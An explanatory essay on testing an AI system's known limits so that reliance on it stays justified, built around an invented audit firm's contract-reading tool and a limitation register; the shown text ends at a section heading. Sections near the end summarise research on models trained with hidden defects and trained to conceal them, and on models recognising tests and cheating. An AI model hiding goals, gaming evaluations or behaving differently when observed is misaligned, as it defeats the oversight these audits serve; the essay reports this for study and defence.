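# Testing an AI system's known limits so that reliance on it stays justified over time

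## What justifies reliance on an automated system, and why the justification lapses

Many organisations let software make or prepare judgements that people used to make, such as whether a payment looks fraudulent, which job applicants get an interview, or what a contract obliges a company to do. Before such a system goes into use, somebody usually runs it on cases whose answers they already know and counts the errors. If the count is low enough, somebody approves the system and staff start to act on its output. But the test covered one version of the system, one batch of cases and one group of users, and all of those keep changing after the approval. Testing for continued reliance means checking repeatedly whether the approval still holds. Its methods come from the engineering of safety-critical computers, from statistics and from auditing. The underlying question of when anyone is entitled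 to believe a machine's output belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief.

An invented example helps to define the terms. An audit firm, which checks other companies' accounts, has a tool that reads 10,000 contracts a month. Of these, 400 contain a clause that changes when the client may record revenue. For instance, if buyers can return the goods, the client may not be able to count the whole sale on the day of delivery. The tool runs on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to process and produce text. The tool flags the contracts in which it detects such a clause, and auditors read only those.

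*Reliance* means acting on a system's output without redoing the work that the output replaces, so the auditors rely on the tool every time they leave an unflagged contract unread. Their reliance rests on a *claim*, which is a checkable statement about the system. Here the claim is that the tool misses at most 5% of the relevant contracts, or 20 out of 400. That 5% is the *tolerance*, the highest error rate at which people may still rely on the system. The firm has to set it before testing, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick a number that the tool has already met. The claim is about missed contracts rather than overall accuracy because a tool that never flagged anything would be right about 9,600 contracts in 10,000, or 96%, yet miss every clause the firm cares about.

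A *limitation* is a stated condition under which people know or expect the system to give worse output; poor scans of paper contracts might be one. The *configured system* is the model together with its prompts, tools, data sources, permissions, controls and setting of use. The claim is about the whole configured system, so the same model with a different prompt is a different system and needs its own evidence.

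### Three accounts of justified trust

Computer engineers have worked on this problem for decades under the name of dependability. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, the standard statement, published in 2004 by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, first defines dependability as the ability to deliver "service that can justifiably be trusted". The University of Pisa's lecture slides on the paper, *Dependability foundations*, describe this as reliance that people can justifiably place on a service. The paper's second definition is the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. It was added because every real system fails sometimes, and people need a criterion for when a system that has failed is still dependable. In the contract example, the tolerance is that criterion, so a tool that misses twelve clauses in a month is still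 dependable, but one that misses thirty is not.

"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" defines trust as accepted dependence, though the acceptance may be unthinking, or even unwilling where there is no alternative. It suggests measuring trust by how little the trusting party has done to guard against the other's failures. By that measure, an audit firm completely trusts its contract-reading tool on any contract that nobody else will open.

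Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, ask for near-complete understanding of how the system works, what could go wrong and what prevents it. Engineers set this out in an assurance case, a structured argument that ties each claim to evidence. Testing alone is not enough. If a system runs for *n* hours without failure and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it runs another *n* hours without failure is only about one half. This assumes that every failure rate was equally plausible at the start, in which case the probability of *m* further failure-free hours is *n*/(*n* + *m*), which falls to a tenth when *m* is nine times *n*. Airliners must meet a rate of about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and a purely test-based argument for that rate would take about 115,000 years of running. Engineers who understand the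 system can forecast further from the same record. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that where engineers already have strong grounds to think a system free of faults, *n* failure-free hours support a forecast of about 10*n*.

A contract reader with a 5% tolerance needs nothing like those numbers, but it is still true that a track record alone justifies reliance for only about as much future use as the past use it covers. For a machine-learned system, that record is most of the evidence anyone has, because the system's behaviour comes from training rather than from a design that somebody can inspect. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler, well-understood guards. That is hard when the guard must itself read a contract, though even a crude keyword search would catch some misses.

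*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and two co-authors, 2020) starts instead from the person who trusts. It says that someone trusts a model when they believe it will keep to a particular contract (roughly what a claim is here) and accept being vulnerable to what it does. The paper keeps the word "trust" for automation that people credit with intentions and allows "reliance" for the rest, so "reliance" is the better word for a tool that reads contracts. Trust is *warranted* if it is caused by the model's actual ability to keep the contract. One could test this by measuring how much people trust the model, making the model worse, and measuring again. If their trust does not change, something else caused it, such as a polished interface, and it is unwarranted even if the model happens to be good. If an audit firm would carry on just as before when its tool began to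 miss a fifth of the clauses without warning, its reliance is already unwarranted, whatever the tool's present error rate.

Warranted trust can come from following the model's reasoning and finding that it matches good reasoning on the task. It can also come from observing the model's behavior, but Jacovi and Miller argue that this is trust in the evaluation. A good test score supports trust only if the test cases have correct answers and represent real cases, the process that generates the cases barely changes over time, and the metric captures the contract. The 96% figure above fails the metric requirement. Nobody can check on the day of the test whether the process that generates the cases will stay stable, so that requirement remains an assumption.

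Computational reliabilism is a philosophical account of what justifies relying on a computer's results. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) developed it for computer simulations, which run through far more steps than a person could check. The paper builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman gives the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup and you can still use that machine tomorrow, tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good than if today's was a fluke from a bad machine. For software, the most important condition is that you still have the same machine, because the supplier may have changed the software overnight.

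Durán and Formanek list four sources of reliability: verification and validation (checking the program against its mathematical model, and its results against the world), robustness analysis (seeing whether differently built models agree), a history of successful and failed implementations, and expert knowledge. Unlike Goldman, they require these sources to be reliable too. If the audit firm scores its tool against an answer key, it needs some reason to believe the key, because auditors wrote it and they miss clauses too. Durán and Formanek say they cannot answer where this chain of justification ends. In practice, it ends when the firm decides that another check could reveal too little to justify the expense.

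The obvious objection to relying on a system's record is that the record does not show why the system works. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell "criminals" from "non-criminals" by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks one group above the other, where 0.5 is chance. When they shuffled the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had not simply memorised noise. Even so, these results do not justify concluding from a stranger's face that the person is a criminal.

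Durán replies that reliability is a propensity, meaning what the system would deliver over an appropriate range of cases, and not just a tally of past successes. People establish it through several kinds of indicator. One is technical performance. Another is whether the system's concepts fit what the relevant experts know. The face classifier fails on this indicator because criminality is a social and legal category. A third is scrutiny by other people through debate, testing and replication. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends the account to people working alongside AI and describes this scrutiny as institutional practices, including stress-testing, that keep reliability open to challenge and correction over time.

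The reply deals with the face classifier but has two weaknesses. Durán admits to offering no weights for the indicators. And asking whether faces could carry the information at all is already asking why the system works, though about the task rather than the mechanism. For the contract tool, that question has a good answer, because the clause is on the page and a trained auditor can find it. But nobody knows how the model finds it, so nobody knows on which unfamiliar contracts it will stop finding it. The tool's track record still has value, but this ignorance limits how far we can extrapolate from it, as Bloomfield and Rushby's arithmetic also showed.

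### Assurance on a date and assurance over a period

Accountants have had to be precise about what a record covers, because their clients outsource so much. A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report is an independent accountant's examination of the controls at a service company, such as a cloud provider, over matters like security, availability and privacy. *Explaining the 3 faces of SOC* (Bourke, 2016) distinguishes two types. A type 1 report covers the description of the system and whether its controls are suitably designed as of a specified date. A type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout a specified period. It also describes the accountant's tests and their results, according to the *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, a table on the US Labor Department's website.

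Suppose the supplier of the contract tool has a rule that a named engineer must approve every change to the model. For a type 1 report dated 31 March, the accountant considers whether the rule, as it stands that day, would achieve its purpose. For a type 2 report covering April to September, the accountant also checks the changes made in those months for the required approvals. If everyone ignores the rule, the accountant may miss this when preparing the type 1 report but should find it when preparing the type 2 report.

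Even a type 2 report covers only a past period. Amy Pawlicki of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) stressed in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that SOC 2 is not a certification, and that accountants should repeat the work every year because things change. Suppliers cover the months between the end of a report's period and the client's year-end with a bridge letter, which is their own statement and is not backed by new testing. Linford & Co's *What Are Bridge (aka Gap) Letters* puts the usual limit at three months and notes that the AICPA sets no specific requirements for such letters.

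A SOC 2 report is also a limited substitute for a user's own tests, because the accountant's opinion is about whether controls gave reasonable assurance that the supplier met its *own* commitments. Unless the supplier promised a 5% miss rate, a clean type 2 report is compatible with a tool that misses 10%. The audit firm can still borrow the distinction between assurance for a date and assurance for a period. Its approval test gave it a result for one date, and to draw conclusions about a period it needs results from throughout that period.

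### How a passed test loses its force

**The inputs change.** Suppose the contract tool misses 2% of the relevant clauses in ordinary digital documents and 20% in scans. At approval, 20 of the 400 relevant contracts are scans, so the tool misses about 12 a month, or 2.9%. Then the firm wins a client with a paper archive, and scans rise to 100 of the 400. The tool now misses about 26, or 6.5%, even though the tool itself has not changed. Its miss rate exceeds the tolerance once scans make up more than a sixth of the relevant contracts. This is usually called *drift*, a change over time in the inputs or in how inputs relate to correct answers.

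IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, faced both sorts of change when it was used outside the United States. Durán reports that it did well in the United States, but that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the local clinicians' best diagnosis. He takes this as a sign that a system may be reliable only locally. However, disagreement with local doctors is not the same as error, and Durán also reports that critics found many of the claims for Watson inflated. Still, a hospital in Seoul could not have learned much from the American results about how well Watson would work for its own patients.

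**The system changes.** Avižienis and colleagues count every modification during use as maintenance, and treat maintenance as a repeat of development. They say engineers should repeat the verification after a correction, in case it did damage elsewhere. When a firm buys in a model, someone else may decide to modify it. In an invented example, the supplier of the contract tool installs a newer model that beats the old one on every public benchmark. The firm's prompt asks for the clause that affects the timing of revenue. The old model listed every candidate, but the new one follows the wording more exactly and returns only the most prominent. Misses rise from 12 a month to 28, which is 7%, although the new model is better at reading contracts. Real deep-learning models do show this kind of sensitivity. Durán cites an experiment by van Rijn and Hutter in which the models' final performance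 varied with how different researchers chose and tuned their settings.

**The users change how they use it.** Jacovi and Miller mention work by Ghassemi and colleagues on a tool for doctors, where the interface could raise the doctors' confidence without significantly raising their accuracy. That finding doesn't cover habits over time, but this kind of confidence leads people to stop checking. Suppose the audit firm approved its tool together with a spot check, in which junior staff open some of the contracts that the tool has cleared. The tool misses 30 clauses, the juniors recover 14, and 16 get through, which is 4%. A year later, the juniors have seen so many correct results that they barely look. They recover 5, and 25 get through, a little over 6%. Testing the tool alone would give the same score on both dates, so it would not detect the decline.

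So the audit firm may rely on its tool on a given day only if it has current evidence that the configured system, including staff, misses no more than 5% of the relevant contracts, and some way of noticing when that is no longer true. A firm can easily have the evidence without a way of noticing changes, and inspectors have found large audit firms that did not monitor how their automated tools affected the quality of their audits. Such a firm may be within its tolerance this month, but if it isn't, it will probably find out from someone else.

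## Listing the known limits and building a test for each

The audit firm cannot tell from a monthly total of missed contracts which kinds its tool tends to miss. An increase in just one of those kinds can push the total over the tolerance, as with the new client's paper archive. So a firm that plans to keep relying on a tool needs a *limitation register*, which lists each of the tool's known limits with a test, a tolerance, an owner (the person responsible for that entry) and the latest result. One scheduled run of all the tests is a *test round*.

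A register covers one tool in one use. The *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, likewise treats certification as applying to an AI tool in the context of a use case. If the audit firm also used its tool to look for leases, it would need a second register, because a bad scan that garbles a returns clause may still leave a lease easy to spot. Firms can define a use broadly or narrowly. A broad definition means fewer certifications but more work on each to get the same assurance.

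### What can go wrong

The FRC sorts the risks to audit quality into three categories: deficient output, misuse of sound output, and non-compliant methodology. Misuse could occur when a tool checks contracts for leases and summarises what it finds, and an auditor mistakes this for a summary of the whole contract and doesn't look for other obligations. A methodology is non-compliant when the firm's own rules allow an approach that falls short of auditing standards, even though the tool works and staff use it as instructed. This could happen if the firm overrates its tool and cuts back its other checks too far.

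Most entries in a register concern deficient output, which the FRC divides into five kinds. In the contract tool they might look like this:

- *Hallucination*: it quotes a returns clause that is not in the contract.
- *Omission*: it leaves out a clause that is there.
- *Distortion*: it turns a 90-day right of return into a 30-day one.
- *Faulty reasoning*: it finds the clause but concludes that the clause has no effect on revenue.
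- *Inconsistency*: it flags a contract on Monday and clears an identical one on Tuesday.

The firm's claim is about missed contracts, so omissions matter most, though faulty reasoning can also cause a miss. A hallucinated clause only wastes an auditor's time, but checking enough of them could take as long as reading every contract.

The FRC attributes these failures to four limitations of language models, along with the finite computing power they can use. It says that models reproduce statistical patterns in language without truly understanding meaning; that they depend on training data that may be incomplete or out of date; that they have a finite capacity and spread their attention unevenly; and that they have a finite context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Testers do not have to settle the dispute over whether language models understand anything. The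 other three limitations are more useful to them because they suggest which contracts to test: very long ones, ones from industries that rarely publish their contracts, and ones in which the model must attend to many clauses at once.

### Three limits of the contract tool

Each entry in the list of limits needs a condition that anyone can apply and an error that anyone can count. "Struggles with complex contracts" is too vague, because two auditors would disagree about which contracts it covers.

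**Clauses split across annexes.** Suppose a contract makes all sales final "except as set out in Annex C", and sixty pages later Annex C lets distributors return unsold stock. A reader needs both passages. Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, tested what happens when no reader has both. He planted sixteen contradictions across four long documents, each between two distant sections. In a software licence, for example, one section capped a liability and another removed the cap. Either one copy of a model read the whole document, or five copies each read a part and the system combined their reviews into one report. Of the ten models he tried, every one that could find the contradictions when it read the whole document lost at least two-thirds of its detection rate when the document was divided.

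Fukui then found that the section labels he had given the five readers did not match the documents. He corrected the labels for two documents and reran one model, Claude Opus 4.7. It found 70 of 80 contradictions (87.5%) reading alone and 12 of 80 (15.0%) when the documents were divided among five copies, so the wrong labels did not cause the drop. The limit comes from how the system is configured, not from the model, and a better model will not remove it while no copy receives both conflicting passages. An audit firm should ask its supplier how the tool divides long contracts before writing any tests.

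This is compatible with the FRC's recommendation to spread difficult work across several steps, because a firm can divide the task without dividing the document. In the regulator's example of a contract-review tool, the model extracts passages in one step and evaluates them in another, and the firm picks a model whose context window can hold entire contracts.

**Scanned pages.** The harm from scanning depends heavily on the document. *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested a model on reading scores from scanned medical forms. Poor scan quality caused 119 of the 497 errors on one questionnaire (23.9%), but only 8 of the 260 errors on a set of cognitive tests (3.1%). The firm therefore needs a figure from its own documents. People usually score optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns an image of a page into text, by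 the share of characters or words it gets wrong. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) points out that the same score can hide errors of very different importance, since one wrong character in a date or an amount can matter more than several elsewhere. The entry should therefore count missed clauses rather than misread characters.

**Amendments that reverse an earlier clause.** Suppose a 2023 contract says that buyers cannot return goods, and a 2025 amendment says that they can. A tool that goes by the older text will miss this contract when looking for ones that allow returns. Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Present and Time Past*, tested this kind of reading with 3,050 questions about 644 official customs documents from Bangladesh, many of which amend earlier ones. The best of nine models averaged 68.5%. Models were better at finding the right version of a rule than at rejecting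 a wrong one, and the best score was 26.7% when the prompt included a superseded version that the model had to disregard.

Those percentages do not carry over to the audit firm. The customs documents mix Bangla with English and use two calendars, and newer models have replaced those tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the firm should worry about the same type of mistake, which probably becomes more common as amendments accumulate. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites work by Prior and colleagues in which models merged amendments into the text of a statute. The result was exactly right for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. The test set should therefore include contracts with one amendment and contracts with several.

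### Setting the tolerances

Before choosing a number, the firm has to decide what counts as an error, and that decision can matter more than the number. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) gave eight audit workpapers to an agent, which is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself. The agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, earned 93.58% with partial credit but only 54.69% under a strict standard. Suppose the contract tool flags the right contract but points to the wrong clause. The firm can count that as a success because the flag will lead an auditor to read the contract. If staff relied on the tool's summary instead, the firm would have to count it as a failure.

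The FRC leaves the tolerance to professional judgement and ties it to how much people will check. In its example of a tool that summarises board minutes, the auditors also read the minutes, and the firm would have tolerated fewer deficiencies if they had not. Nobody rereads the contracts that the contract tool clears, so its tolerances must together allow no more than 20 misses in 400. A register that does this might look as follows, assuming for simplicity that no contract falls under two limits.

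| Limit | Relevant contracts a month | Tolerance | Misses allowed | Main test | Owner | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages arrive as images | 100 | 8% | 8 | Real scans; scanned copies of digital contracts | Head of document intake | 20%, failed |
| Clause split between contract and annex | 40 | 10% | 4 | Planted clauses | Technical lead | 6%, passed |
| Amendment reverses an earlier clause | 30 | 10% | 3 | Real and invented amendments | Revenue specialist | 8%, passed |
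| None of the above | 230 | 2% | 4.6 | Random real contracts | Head of audit quality | 2%, passed |

The tool is allowed 19.6 misses a month, or 4.9%. At the rate in the latest test result, it misses 20 scans a month, which exceeds the allowance even before counting misses from the other rows. Until the tool passes the test for scans, auditors should read the scanned contracts themselves.

The register also has to record how common each condition is. If scans rose to 200 a month and ordinary contracts fell to 130, the tool could be exactly at the tolerance in every row and still miss 25.6 contracts, or 6.4%. So the owners need to redo the sum whenever the mix of contracts changes, even if the test results stay the same.

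### Choosing and labelling real cases

The FRC suggests testing a tool on four kinds of case. *Expected* cases are the tool's normal work. *Edge* cases are extreme but still within its intended use, such as a 300-page contract or a one-page order form. *Diverse* cases vary in ways that nobody has a particular reason to think will cause problems. The FRC includes them because it is hard to predict where such an opaque tool will perform badly. *Known-issue* cases target weaknesses already on the list, which are the first three rows of the register. In the FRC's contract-review example, testers vary the industry and terminology, and include some deliberately ambiguous contracts to see whether the model requests human help.

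Testers should score each kind of case separately. If the tool misses 2% of 100 expected cases and 20% of 100 edge cases, the combined rate of 11% doesn't reflect the mix of cases the firm handles in any month. Only expected cases, in their usual proportions, can be used to estimate the overall miss rate.

The best evidence comes from fresh real cases that experts have labelled. The firm draws recent contracts at random, including ones the tool did not flag. Two auditors read each contract without seeing the tool's answer or each other's, and a third settles their disagreements. Then the firm compares the tool's flags with the auditors' labels.

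Only 4% of the firm's contracts contain a relevant clause, so the auditors would have to read about 2,500 contracts to find 100 that do. How many they need and how to allow for the auditors' mistakes are statistical questions. There are also ready-made answer keys. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) used one called CUAD, a public set of 510 commercial contracts in which experts have marked 41 types of clause. A set like that is good for comparing suppliers, but the contracts are not the firm's own, and because they are public, a model may have been trained on them.

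### Seeded errors

A *seeded error* is a planted case whose correct answer is known. To seed the contract tool, a tester takes a real contract that auditors have confirmed has no relevant clause and adds one, preferably in wording taken from another real contract. The tester records where the clause is, keeps an unaltered copy of the contract, and runs both versions through the tool like ordinary work. The tester then counts the planted clauses the tool missed and the clean copies it flagged, and removes both versions so that they don't end up in an audit. The same technique can test the staff who review a tool's output.

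Relevant contracts are scarce, but a tester can make 100 in any category by seeding flaws. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) used language models to produce more than 7,500 altered contracts. They planted five types of flaw (ambiguity, omission, misused terms, broken structure and inconsistency), and each flaw conflicted either with another part of the contract or with the law.

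Their results also show why the clean copies matter. On altered contracts from CUAD, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected between 90% and 96% of the flawed documents, depending on the type of flaw, but slightly more than half of its alarms were for contracts that nobody had altered. A program that flagged every contract would have scored about as well. Fukui guarded against this by also running every document without its contradictions.

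### Metamorphic tests

Sometimes nobody knows the right answer for a contract and finding out would cost too much. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. In *metamorphic testing*, which dates from 1998, the tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the answer, then checks whether the old and new answers are related as expected, without needing to know if either is correct. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of replacing a word with a synonym that has the same emotional tone, which should not change whether a program classes a review as positive.

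Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as an implication. If the inputs stand in a certain relation, the outputs must stand in a certain relation too. Write *f*(*x*) for the tool's answer on contract *x*, either "flag" or "no flag". Three relations for the contract tool would be:

- If *y* is a printed and scanned copy of *x*, then *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x*).
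- If *y* is *x* with one of its clauses moved to an annex and a reference left in its place, then *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x*).
- If *y* is *x* with an added amendment that gives buyers a right to return the goods, then *f*(*y*) = "flag", whatever *f*(*x*) was.

The tester picks a relation, takes any contract, makes the change, runs the system on both versions and looks for pairs of results that break the relation. A person then examines those pairs. No one needs to have labelled the original contract, so a firm can run thousands of these tests overnight.

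Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 earlier papers, including one that imitates OCR errors. They programmed 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on three models that are now old. On average, 18% of the tests failed, and these failures exposed some faults that tests with labelled answers had missed. But the researchers checked 937 of the failures by hand and found that many were false alarms, mostly because it is hard to alter a text automatically without changing its meaning. For example, replacing "shall" with "may" in a contract turns a duty into an option.

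The other weakness of metamorphic tests is that a tool can pass them while being consistently wrong. If the contract tool misses a clause in both the digital file and the scan, the two results still satisfy the rule. These tests can therefore reveal that a limit exists, but the firm needs cases with known answers to establish that the tool's miss rate is at most 5%.

### Testing automated auditors with planted defects

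A firm that uses a second AI system to look for faults in the first needs to know how often the second system finds a fault that is there. AI developers have the same problem on a larger scale with automated auditors, which are agents that question a model to uncover hidden or unintended behaviour. To test an auditor, researchers train a model to have a particular defect and then see whether the auditor can find it.

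Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports on three such agents. The first, an investigator, tried to work out the hidden goal of a model trained to keep it secret. It succeeded 13% of the time, and 42% of the time when the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings. The second wrote tests for a behaviour researchers specified, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third searched for anything worrying and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, although a person then had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced.

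In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test with 14 defects, such as flattering the user, inventing citations, or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They taught each defect to models in two ways, with example conversations or with documents that described the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. The auditor, running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, talked to a target and then made ten guesses about its defect, succeeding if any was right. It did this 16 times with each set of tools on each target.

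With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write varied openings for the target to continue, outside the usual chat format. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the defect. The average success rate across the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, the auditor did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with none.

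These rates determine how much a clean report lowers the chance that a model has a serious defect. Let *p* be that chance before the audit, and *d* the chance that the auditor finds a defect that is there. If the auditor never raises a false alarm, the chance of a defect after a clean report is *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*). Suppose *p* is 30%. A clean report lowers it to about 22% if the auditor finds 35.5% of defects, to about 15% with a detection rate of 58.0%, and only to 25% with a rate of 22.2%. An audit firm that has a second model double-check its contract tool should seed errors to measure *d* before relying on the second model's clean reports.

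The published rates may overstate how well auditors perform. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model for one narrow behaviour may leave clearer traces than a defect that emerges on its own. Anthropic also acknowledges that planted behaviours may not resemble real ones, and that its researchers developed the investigator on the same task they used to score it. Auditors that run on newer models may well do better, but the models they audit are also improving, so a firm or developer has to keep measuring these rates.

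### How a passed test can mislead

A test score no longer predicts how a tool will perform on new contracts if the test cases were used to develop the tool, which can happen without any intention to cheat. A supplier may train its model on internet text that includes CUAD and its answers, or the firm's own staff may adjust the prompt until the tool gets every test contract right. To prevent this, the firm can keep a private set of cases that neither the supplier nor the people who write the prompts ever see, and replace any case that leaks. If the tool finds 98% of the clauses in old cases and 91% in fresh ones, 91% is the better estimate of how it will perform on new contracts.

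Test cases also go out of date when contract templates or accounting rules change, and some answers in the key were wrong from the start. AI can help find faulty cases, but one model is not enough. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested automated checkers on known faults in a set of biology tasks. Gemini 3.0 Flash exactly identified 45.8% of the faults, while five models together identified 83.3%.

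Seeded errors are often easier to find than real ones. Roy Choudhury and colleagues had a model review every planted flaw and kept only the strong, meaningful contradictions. This produced a clean answer key but removed the subtle cases. Auditors who write seeds by hand also tend to favor obvious errors. They write "the buyer may return the goods within 30 days", whereas the clause that causes trouble might be half a sentence in a schedule of rebates.

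The audit firm can check for this by running seeds and freshly labelled real cases in the same round. If the tool misses 2% of the seeds but 6% of the real clauses, the seed results cannot support the 5% claim. Rerunning the same seeds is still useful, because a rise in their miss rate from 2% to 6% would show that something has changed. Testers can also make better seeds by copying the form of clauses that the tool has missed.

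Finally, some AI systems can recognise a test and may behave differently in it. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, developed a measure of how hard it is to tell automated tests of coding models from real use. The average score rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the tests used real instructions, tools and code. The rate at which the models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. That is mildly reassuring, but even the improved tests were fairly easy to recognise, so fully realistic ones might give a different result.

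A contract reader has less opportunity for this than an agent that writes code, and precautions are easy. The firm can give test contracts ordinary file names and send them through the normal intake, mixed in with real work. This also helps because the supplier might process anything in a folder called "test" with different settings.

### Finding limits that are not on the list

Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, warn that without a systematic list of failures, engineers write tests for the ones they happen to think of. The last row of the contract tool's register, "none of the above", is one defence against this. It contains the misses that no listed limit explains, so somebody should read each one and check what it has in common with the others. Software can do some of the sorting. In *OCR or Not?* (2026), a language model assigned each wrong extraction to a category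 from a prepared list and could add a new category when none fitted. For unclear cases, the researchers also gave a model the image of the page.

Comparing the tool with other models is a less dependable way to find new limits, because different models can have the same limit. For instance, all nine models that Sobhani and colleagues tested were poor at disregarding a superseded version of a rule. If the audit firm had several models read a contract and they all agreed, they could all be using the same outdated clause, and only a person who reads contracts that the tool has cleared would discover the mistake.

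People can also try to provoke failures, though most attempts don't work. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tried to provoke a specified kind of bad behaviour from AI systems. On average, 4.0% of their attempts worked, rising to 14.2% when an AI assistant helped them. But 35 of the 71 never succeeded, with or without help. A firm that gives this job to one conscientious employee for a week therefore has roughly even odds of learning nothing, and would do better to spread the same hours over several people.

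Staff who use a tool every day often already know its weaknesses. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed an outside review that includes interviews with everyone involved, from managers to end users. They tried it on a tool that tags business documents at a large company and on one that allocates housing assistance at a public agency, and found problems particular to each. At the audit firm, an interviewer might learn that one team has quietly stopped using the tool for construction contracts. That belongs in the register as a new entry, whose owner then has to estimate how common such contracts are, build a test, and fit the new tolerance within the 20 misses a month.

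### Retiring an entry

Entries should also be removed from the register as models improve, since every test costs money. The entry for scanned pages is a good candidate, but a good OCR score is only a reason to rerun its test, not to delete it. When Sobhani and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract the text of their customs documents, the people who checked it found errors in only 0.07% to 0.08% of words. At that rate, a 10,000-word contract would still have seven or eight wrong words, and one of them could be the "not" in "may not return".

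A sensible rule is to retire an entry when the tool does no worse under that condition than on ordinary contracts, on fresh real cases, in at least two test rounds. The scans then join the last row of the register, where the stricter 2% tolerance applies to them. The owner should keep a few of the old test cases and run them after every update, because an update can bring an old weakness back. (The FRC also lists updates that materially alter a tool's performance among the reasons to certify it again.)

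If the tool still sends different parts of a contract to different copies of the model, a new model alone doesn't justify removing the entry for clauses split across annexes. The supplier would have to change how the tool divides contracts, and the firm would then have to test the change.

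## Choosing how many cases to test and how often

The limitation register lists a 6% miss rate for the contract tool on clauses split between a contract and an annex. The tolerance is 10%, but whether the tool passed depends on how many contracts the firm tested. Auditors use tables to answer the same question when they check a sample of a client's transactions to see how often its staff broke a rule. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* gives an upper limit on the true failure rate. The limit is 14.8% after 3 failures in 50 cases, and still 10.3% after 9 in 150. At a 6% failure rate, a firm needs about 170 cases to bring the limit under 10%. The register should therefore list the number of misses and the number of cases, not just the percentage.

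### What a clean test supports

The arithmetic is easiest when the tool makes no mistakes in the test. If the tool misses a share *p* of relevant contracts and the firm tests *n* of them, drawn at random, the chance that it misses none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 5%, that chance is 5.1% for 58 contracts and 4.8% for 59. A tool that misses more than 5% of relevant contracts therefore has less than one chance in twenty of getting through 59 without a miss. Statisticians describe 59 clean cases as supporting a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence.

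For any other tolerance *p*, *n* is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up. That gives 299 clean cases for "at most 1%" and 2,995 for "at most 0.1%". Srivastava (2026) gives the same counts in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system may be used. Lower confidence requires fewer cases. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives about 45 for a 5% tolerance at 90% confidence.

The firm also has to decide in advance which kind of limit it will quote, because otherwise it could wait for the results and choose whichever one passes. A one-sided 95% limit has a 5% risk of falling below the true rate. A two-sided 95% interval splits that risk between its two ends, so its upper end has a risk of only 2.5% and lies higher. For 60 clean contracts, the one-sided limit is 4.9%, which passes, but the two-sided interval ends at 6.0%, which fails. The firm would need 72 clean contracts to pass with the two-sided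 interval.

Under either convention, the chance that a passing tool is good enough depends partly on how many of the tested tools were bad, so it need not be 95%. Suppose a firm tests 100 tools, of which 90 miss 6% of the clauses and 10 miss 1%. On average, 2.3 of the 90 and 5.5 of the 10 will get through 59 contracts without a miss, so about three in ten of the tools that pass exceed the tolerance. The 5% that auditors call the "risk of overreliance" is the risk that a bad tool passes, not the share of passing tools that are bad.

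Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to choose the number of cases using the odds that the system is bad and how much worse it would be to approve a bad system than to delay a good one. The tester states both before the test. Starting from even odds, a tester who thinks a wrong approval is 100 times as bad as a wrong delay needs a result that is 100 times as likely from a good system as from a bad one. If "bad" means missing 5% and "good" means missing 2.5%, that takes 178 clean contracts instead of 59.

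All of these numbers assume that the test contracts are a random draw from the firm's real work. Without some link between the two, as Kaur points out, a clean test puts no upper limit at all on the failure rate in use. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real questions to chatbots and found that the prompts within a set resembled each other at least three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. (Real attacks may look more like the test prompts than ordinary questions do.)

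### The chance that a good tool fails

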